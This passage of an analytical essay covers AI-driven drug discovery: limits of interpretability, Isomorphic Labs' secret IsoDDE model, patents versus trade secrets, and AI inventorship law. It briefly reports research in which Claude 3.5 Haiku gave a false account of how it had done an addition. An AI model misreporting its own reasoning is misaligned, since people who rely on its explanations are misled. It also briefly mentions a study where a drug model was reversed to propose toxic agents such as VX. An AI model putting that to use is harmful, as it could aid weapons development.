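Research on chess suggests that explanations of a model in human terms can be incomplete. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examines a network that is built like a language model and plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human ideas such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which do more to produce the strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.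 An explanation in human terms would therefore cover the network's early processing much better than its decisions.

Asking the model to explain itself is no safer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path in the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it had not used. An inventor who asks a language model why it proposed a molecule could easily get an explanation that is just as fluent and wrong, and might paste it into a patent application in good faith.

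Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) offer a reasonable defense of sparse autoencoders, arguing that they are poor for acting on concepts people already know but good for discovering new ones. On this view, it matters little that two autoencoders find different features. If either one points researchers to fragment length, and fragment length then predicts disease in new patients, that autoencoder has been useful. Goodfire similarly describes interpretability as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first.

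This reply works for true and usable explanations, because experiments can confirm them however the researcher arrived at them. It doesn't defend claims about the model itself. If a company says that its network is safe to use on children because it relies only on a well-understood signal, an unfaithful explanation could hide that the network relies on something else. The random-weights experiment suggests an easy safeguard, which is to run the method on an untrained copy of the model and report how convincing the explanations look.

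### What a patent office could accept

The US patent office doesn't ask how an applicant arrived at an explanation. A fragment such as Wong's would be evidence of a link between structure and function, and much stronger evidence if the applicant had tested molecules with and without it. After *Cortright*, the applicant would be wise to put the explanation in the description but not in the claims.

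Explanations could help even more with patent claims to models. Neither China's hypothetical cancer predictor nor the furnace patent in *T 1669/21* identified the inputs that matter, which a list like the eleven fragment measurements would have done.

In the United States, though, a true explanation can be harder to patent than an opaque one. The Supreme Court held in *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) that a natural relationship between something in the blood and a patient's condition is a law of nature, which nobody can patent. The Federal Circuit applied this in *Ariosa v. Sequenom* (2015) to a test on fetal cell-free DNA. So the discovery that short fragments signal Alzheimer's is probably not patentable by itself, however well someone explains it. In *Illumina v. Ariosa* (2020), the same court allowed claims to a laboratory method that separates fetal DNA by removing the longer fragments. Prima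 Mente might get a patent on a new way to prepare samples, but it would protect only part of the finding's value.

Claiming the model instead wouldn't solve this, because *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable either. A company in this position has a strong reason not to publish the fragment measurements or the model.

### What a journal and a regulator could accept

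Journals already accept explanations of this kind as results. Nature published Wong's fragments, and PNAS published AlphaZero's concepts even though the method yields no written description. Editors could reasonably ask for a few checks that take little work. Authors could delete the supposed cause from the input and report what happens to the output, repeat the analysis on an untrained model, and show how well people do with the explanation alone. Schut's team did the last check unusually thoroughly, and the eleven-number formula is another good example. Authors who can't show any of this could still present the explanation as a hypothesis.

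The FDA would give a fragment or a feature very little weight as evidence that a drug works. Mechanistic evidence that supports a single trial has to be about what the drug does in the body, and a fragment or feature is only about what a network responds to. Wong's measurements of the proton motive force would be more relevant, but they didn't come from the network.

For a diagnostic test, the benefit is more practical. The FDA regulates such tests as medical devices and mainly wants to know how accurately they classify the patients they are meant for. The first blood test it cleared to help diagnose Alzheimer's, in May 2025, measures two proteins with a known connection to the disease. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow down the signals its model might be using before it could validate specific biomarkers and move towards approval. A formula with eleven inputs is much easier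 to validate than a network with 7 billion weights. The company can settle on the formula in advance, other laboratories can repeat the test, and reviewers can see how storing blood samples for too long would affect the result.

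## Isomorphic Labs and the choice of secrecy

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced a stronger system called the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. It published test results but not the model, its design or its training data. AlphaFold 3's developers had at least published a detailed description, and they released the code six months later. The IsoDDE results appeared in the company's own technical report, so no journal editor could ask for more detail.

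### What the company disclosed and withheld

The 27-page report, Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), covers four tasks. In the accompanying announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) gives a main result for each:

- **Placing a small molecule in a protein.** On the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, the benchmark of complexes unlike the training data, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3.
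- **Predicting how an antibody meets its target.** On 334 unfamiliar complexes, IsoDDE made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1.
- **Estimating how strongly a molecule binds.** IsoDDE beat physics-based simulations on some public benchmarks, although the simulations start from an experimental crystal structure and IsoDDE does not.
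- **Finding places where a drug could attach.** For 15 years researchers knew of one main pocket on the protein cereblon. In 2026 an experiment revealed a second, which is hidden until a molecule occupies it. IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone.

Outsiders can't check these results because they can't run the system. They also can't tell what produced the results. *STORM* (2026), which introduces a rival method for predicting binding strength, leaves IsoDDE out of its comparisons for this reason. Isomorphic gave a cutoff date for its training data but not the contents, so a higher score might only mean that IsoDDE had better data.

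Scientists admired the results and complained about the secrecy. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, a reprint of a Nature news story, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University calls IsoDDE a major advance but adds that "we know nothing of the details". He is most impressed by its accuracy on molecules very different from the training data, which suggests to him that the company has done something new.

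Others disagreed about what that was. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private protein structures, so nobody outside knows how much private data helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2, doubted that such data was essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. If Corso is right, other groups can hope to match IsoDDE by improving their methods, but if private data made the difference, they may never catch up.

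Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, attributed the results to computing power, data and algorithms, and said the company had no plans to reveal its "secret sauce". When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on November 17, it still described IsoDDE as proprietary, and none of its drugs had reached human trials. In his review of the company's first five years, as described in 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙* (2026), Jaderberg identifies the protein in one of his main examples only as "Target D". According to Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, the drug company MSD is now combining its own private data with IsoDDE.

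### What a medicine gives away

A company can't keep a drug's structure secret once it sells the drug. The label gives the chemical formula, and any competent chemist can analyze a tablet, but the tablet reveals almost nothing about how the company found the molecule.

| What the company knows | Does selling the drug reveal it? | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule's structure | Yes | Patent |
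| The disease and the dose | Yes, on the label | Patent on the use |
| The manufacturing method | Partly | Patent or secrecy |
| The model and its weights | No | Secrecy |
| The training data | No | Secrecy |
| The failed candidates | Only those that reach larger human trials | Secrecy |

Failed candidates are valuable because rivals could use a list of them to avoid dead ends, and because a neural network needs failures to learn from. About 95 percent of the compounds that trained the halicin network did not inhibit the growth of *E. coli*. In the United States, companies must register most drug trials beyond Phase I and report the results, but they don't have to report molecules that failed in a dish or in mice.

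The company can patent the molecule either way, so it only has to choose between a patent and secrecy for the discovery system. It can't easily put off that choice, because under US law a company that has sold products made by a secret process for more than a year generally can't patent that process. The Federal Circuit confirmed this in *Celanese v. ITC* (2024). It is less clear whether the same rule covers a secret method of designing a product.

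### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows when secrecy pays. Suppose a discovery earns a profit of P every year, and the owner discounts future money at r = 8 percent a year, so that a dollar received t years from now is worth e^(−0.08t) dollars today. A secret can leak, or a rival can discover the same thing independently, which trade secret law allows. If this happens at a steady yearly rate L and ends the profit, the chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−Lt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future years gives the value of the secret:

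P / (r + L)

A patent lasts 20 years and also stops independent discoverers. But a rival may be able to avoid its claims, so suppose that it protects only a share s of the profit. Its value is:

sP(1 − e^(−20r)) / r ≈ 10sP

The secret is worth more when r + L is less than about 1/(10s).

| Share of the profit that the patent protects | Value of the patent | Secrecy wins if L is below | Average life of a secret at that rate |
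|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10P | 2% | 50 years |
| 50% | 5P | 12% | 8 years |
| 25% | 2.5P | 32% | 3 years |

Narrow claims therefore favor secrecy. After *Amgen v. Sanofi*, a company that designs proteins with AI may be able to claim only the sequences it lists, which would put it in the lower rows. The discovery model probably belongs there too, because a patent on it would be hard to get and enforce. By contrast, a company needs a patent on a marketed drug, because the drug's structure is public from the first day, which makes L very large.

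This is only an illustration. It assumes that the profit never declines, which is unrealistic for an AI system. If the system also loses 30 percent of its value each year because better ones appear, a secret's unlimited life is worth almost nothing, and a patent that protected the whole profit would nearly always be better. Secrecy would still be better than a patent that protected half the profit unless L was above about 38 percent.

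IsoDDE gives a rough idea of how large L can be. In July 2026, five months after the announcement, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) released OpenDDE, a model anyone can use, in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*. They report that it matches IsoDDE on several benchmarks, although their chart for antibodies still shows a small gap. On 164 newly published antibody complexes, OpenDDE predicted 66.4 percent of the interfaces acceptably, against 51 percent for the next best open model. Training took about 414,000 chip-hours, spread over several hundred chips, which would cost a little over $800,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

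If a secret like this typically lasted five months, L would be 240 percent a year and the secret would be worth only about 0.4P. But one example can't establish a rate, and the team matched only part of IsoDDE. They focused on proteins binding to other proteins, and don't claim that OpenDDE is good at placing small molecules or estimating how strongly they bind, which are Isomorphic's main selling points for ordinary pills. A patent might not have helped much against them either, because they built their own system without Isomorphic's recipe and could easily have ended up outside the patent's claims.

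### How companies say they choose

Evidence about real companies roughly fits the illustration. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000) asked managers at 1,478 research laboratories of US manufacturers how well different methods had protected their inventions. On average, they considered secrecy effective for about 51 percent of their new products, and patents effective for about 35 percent. For new processes, the figures were about 51 percent and 23 percent. Managers in the drug industry considered the two about equally effective for products.

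In a survey by Edwin Mansfield (1986), drug companies estimated that without patents they would not have developed about 60 percent of their recent inventions, compared with 14 percent across all industries. Petra Moser (2012) found that chemical inventors at nineteenth-century exhibitions seldom patented until advances such as the periodic table made it easier for rivals to work out what was in a product.

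These studies suggest that companies patent products that buyers can take apart and keep processes secret when buyers never see them. Isomorphic's secrecy is what one would expect, since a drug-design model is a process that nobody outside the company sees. However, the surveys record managers' opinions and are decades older than these models. Managers in 1994 could not have foreseen a rival rebuilding much of their company's research process in five months.

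### An invention that no human conceived

AI discovery gives companies another reason to prefer secrecy. A US patent must name the people who conceived the invention, which means they formed a definite idea of it in their minds. If a model proposed the molecule, the company may not be able to name anyone who conceived it.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule. He says his AI system, DABUS, invented a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface. In 2019 he filed two US patent applications naming DABUS as the only inventor, and said that he had not contributed to the conception. The patent office refused them. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit agreed, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the judges read as a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

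R&D World reports that patent authorities in Europe, Britain, Australia and several other places also refused the patent, while South Africa granted it without examining its merits. Germany's patent court accepted a compromise that named Thaler as the inventor "who prompted" DABUS, though Thaler objects that DABUS doesn't work by prompting. A Swiss court indicated in 2025 that a person could be the inventor by supplying the training data, shaping the AI's processing and recognizing that the output was patentable.

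Thaler had disclaimed any part in the inventions, so his case did not settle what happens when people and an AI system both contribute. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) addresses that question. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and notes that inventors have always been free to use other people's ideas and help. Under the guidance, a person who works with an AI system is the inventor if they had a specific, settled solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan.

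This replaced guidance from 2024, under which examiners asked whether the human's contribution was significant enough to make them a joint inventor. The office dropped that test for a person working alone with AI, since a machine can't be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, think the office changed its emphasis but not the law, and now encourages examiners to be more flexible. The office also presumes that the inventors named on an application are the right ones, so examiners will seldom question inventorship.

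A competitor in court is more likely to raise it. For example, a generative model designed the antibiotic DN1 without a starting fragment. The researchers set the goal and the filters and chose which designs to make, but nobody had thought of DN1's structure before the model produced it.

A challenger could cite *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994) to argue that the DN1 team only confirmed the model's idea. In that case, scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT, and scientists at the National Institutes of Health then showed that it blocked the virus in human cells. For most of the patents, the Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists were the inventors and that the government scientists had only confirmed their idea.

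The team could answer by citing *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), in which the patent office's appeal board decided that a researcher who identified the active structure among several had invented it, because nobody had conceived that compound before. If only a human mind can conceive, nobody had conceived DN1 until a chemist recognized it on the list and had it made. Courts have similarly credited chemists who made a substance by accident, once they knew what it was. This seems the better argument for a molecule that people chose, made and tested, but it is much weaker for the thousands of designs on the same list that nobody examined.

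### Doubt about whether an idea will work

In a May 2025 decision on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the Federal Circuit clarified what inventors need to know. The University of California and its partners were fighting the Broad Institute over who first invented the use of CRISPR in eukaryotic cells, such as those of plants and animals. The patent office's appeal board had sided with Broad, partly because the California scientists had doubted that their system would work in such cells.

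According to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* (2025), the court held that the board was wrong to require proof that the inventors knew their invention would work. The board should have asked whether their idea was definite enough for a skilled person to carry it out without extensive experimentation, and the court sent the case back for the board to apply this test. Schwabe's *The Regents of the University of California v. The Broad Institute, Inc* also explains that an inventor doesn't have to be certain that the idea will succeed.

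Sherkow (2025), in *A "Bare Hope of A Result"*, argues that the decision contradicts itself and fits poorly with the older rule that a mere hope of a result is not conception. A judge can't easily set aside inventors' doubts and still count their failed experiments, because those failures are evidence about how definite their idea was.

The ruling helps people who discover things they can't explain, because a chemist can conceive the use of a molecule without knowing why it works or being sure that it will. It doesn't help if no person had the molecule in mind. Suppose a model lists 20 antibody sequences and a scientist expects about three of them to bind. Her uncertainty about which three is probably harmless, since she has a definite idea of each sequence. The court did not have to answer the separate question of whether the idea is hers.

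### A mistake that the owner can't correct

Naming the wrong inventors can invalidate a patent. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026), two employees of Fortress Iron and two employees of a quality-control contractor developed the final designs for deck railings, but Fortress left one of the contractor's employees off its patents. US law lets an owner correct this kind of mistake only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard, and Fortress could not find the omitted inventor. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit therefore held the patents invalid in April 2026.

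Lawyers at the firm Sterne Kessler see a risk here for AI-assisted inventions. If a court decided that a model had supplied an essential part of the idea, the named inventors would not have conceived the whole invention. The owner could not fix this by naming the model too, because a model can't legally be an inventor. The patent office's guidance doesn't remove the risk, since courts don't have to follow it.

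This may never become a problem. A judge who agrees with the office that AI is only a tool would see no missing inventor, whereas the inventor missing from Fortress's patents was a person. But nobody knows how a court would rule. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, report that there is almost no case law on the subject and propose filing test cases to create some. They also point out that a human inventor left off a patent can sue to be named but a machine can't, so the usual way of exposing a false list of inventors doesn't work.

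They add that most countries don't require applicants to disclose how they made an invention. Together with the inventorship rule, this gives companies a reason not to mention AI's role. A company that boasts that its model designed a drug gives its future opponents a quotation to use in court, which it could avoid by naming its chemists and not mentioning the model. A patent lawsuit could still expose the company's records, including its prompts and the model's output. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* advises litigators to prepare for claims that an applicant withheld AI-generated analyses from the patent office.

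A company can have a reason to hide how it made a discovery even when it patents the result. This motive is separate from wanting to keep the model from competitors, and it would remain even if the company published the model.

### Filing without naming an inventor

The Sterne Kessler lawyers want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without identifying any inventor. They would replace the word "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", and drop the oath that each inventor now has to sign. The patent would still have to describe the invention fully. They think these changes would end the incentive to misdescribe the AI's role, and that companies would no longer turn to secrecy out of concern that their patents were unsafe.

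One objection is constitutional. The Constitution lets Congress give exclusive rights to "Inventors", and a trial judge in Thaler's parallel copyright case quoted James Madison's remark that, for copyrights and inventions alike, the public good coincides with "the claims of individuals", which suggests that Madison had human beings in mind. The appeals court affirmed on the wording of the copyright statute alone, so Congress may be free to change the rule, but the question is unsettled.

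Ownership is a more practical difficulty. At present, rights begin with the human inventors, who usually sign them over to an employer. Without inventors, a court would need another way to decide who owns the rights. If MSD's data and Isomorphic's model together produce a molecule, either company could claim to own it. Large companies would settle this by contract, but a university that ran a rented model might find that, under the small print, the molecule belonged to someone else. Scientists could also lose credit, and some would lose the royalties their universities share with named inventors.

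Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, prefer to keep a human name on the patent. They argue that people and AI systems now work together so closely that nobody can reliably separate their contributions, so the law should stop trying. The inventor would be the person who directed the work and turned the idea into a working invention, even if the AI supplied the crucial insight. This rule is easier to administer than one that requires finding the moment of conception, and the DN1 team would clearly qualify. But unless courts applied the rule only to ideas that came from machines, it would overturn the principle in *Burroughs Wellcome* that carrying out an idea is not the same as having it.

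Either change would make patents on AI-found molecules safer, and so give companies less reason to hide how they found them. It would probably do little to reduce secrecy about a system like IsoDDE, because Isomorphic can easily name the people who built it.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The best argument for secrecy is that someone has to pay for these systems. Investors put $5 billion into Isomorphic in November 2026, presumably because they expect it to have an advantage over its rivals. Drug companies also hold thousands of protein structures that they would never give to a public project but may share with a partner that keeps them confidential. If the law forced Isomorphic to publish everything, some of this research might not happen.

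Safety is another possible argument for secrecy. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reversed a model that normally steered away from toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. A more accurate model of how molecules bind to proteins could make such a search more dangerous. But Urbina's team used publicly available data and software, so keeping one company's model secret removes only part of the risk. In the Nature interview, Jaderberg spoke about competition, not misuse. Safety could justify withholding the weights, but it is a poor reason to withhold a list of the public databases used in training.

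But secrecy also hinders research. Scientists can't learn from IsoDDE's methods or find its weaknesses, the way they found AlphaFold 3's once they could run it. Hua and colleagues believe they have caught up on several benchmarks but can't tell whether the design, the data or the amount of computing mattered most. Other teams will spend time and money finding out what Isomorphic already knows. By contrast, more than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used the free database of AlphaFold predictions, by Isomorphic's own estimate.

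The published scores helped other scientists by showing what was possible. Corso called them a new baseline to match and pass, and Jaderberg hoped that they would "galvanize" other teams. For antibody structures, secrecy seems to have delayed everyone else by less than a year, which is a small loss if the investment depended on secrecy. For small molecules the delay may be much longer, and it could be permanent if outsiders can't rebuild the system without private data.

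### Disclosure in stages

The law could require partial disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, study secret algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants. They propose giving different audiences different information at different times, possibly through an intermediary. Companies would first disclose their systems' error rates, which reveal few secrets, and would have to explain more if a suspicious pattern appeared. They also argue that companies can usually disclose the characteristics of their training data and their main design choices without harming innovation, even if nobody can interpret the system.

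For IsoDDE, this would mean a breakdown of the training data by source and type, which might be enough for *STORM* and other projects to make fair comparisons. An independent laboratory could also run blind tests without seeing the weights. But the legal basis would be weaker, because Cofone and Strandburg justify disclosure by treating those who decide about loans or jobs as agents of the public, and a company that designs molecules doesn't make decisions about individuals.

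Another possibility is to let the company keep its secret for a fixed period. If it had to publish after ten years, the illustration gives the share of the secret's value that it would lose as e^(−10(r + L)):

| Yearly rate at which such secrets leak (L) | Chance that it is still secret after ten years | Value the owner loses by having to publish then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 37% |
| 12% | 30% | 14% |
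| 50% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The owner's loss is always less than half the chance that the public learns something new, because profits ten years away are worth less than half as much today. But the rule costs the owner least when the secret would have come out anyway. The rule would matter most for secrets that outsiders can't rediscover, such as private data, and the owners of those secrets would resist it most.

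Authorities would also need a way to make companies comply. A patent office could offer protection to companies that deposit their models confidentially and let the public see them later, much as it does with microbes, but companies content with secrecy would decline. A drug regulator has more power, because a company can't sell a medicine without its approval, and the FDA already reads manufacturing secrets in confidence. It has little reason to ask how a drug was discovered, though, since the trials show whether the drug works.

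Congress could make disclosure a condition of approval, but it would have to announce the condition before companies submit their data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned secret test data on pesticides, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it publishes secrets it had promised to keep, but owes nothing to companies that submitted data knowing the law allowed disclosure.

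Failed drug candidates may be the easiest place to start requiring disclosure. A company that has abandoned a target loses little by publishing the molecules that didn't work, and other laboratories could use the results to avoid repeating the tests and to train their own models. A regulator could ask for the list when it approves the successful drug from the same program. This would miss programs that produced no drug, which probably have the longest lists of failures.
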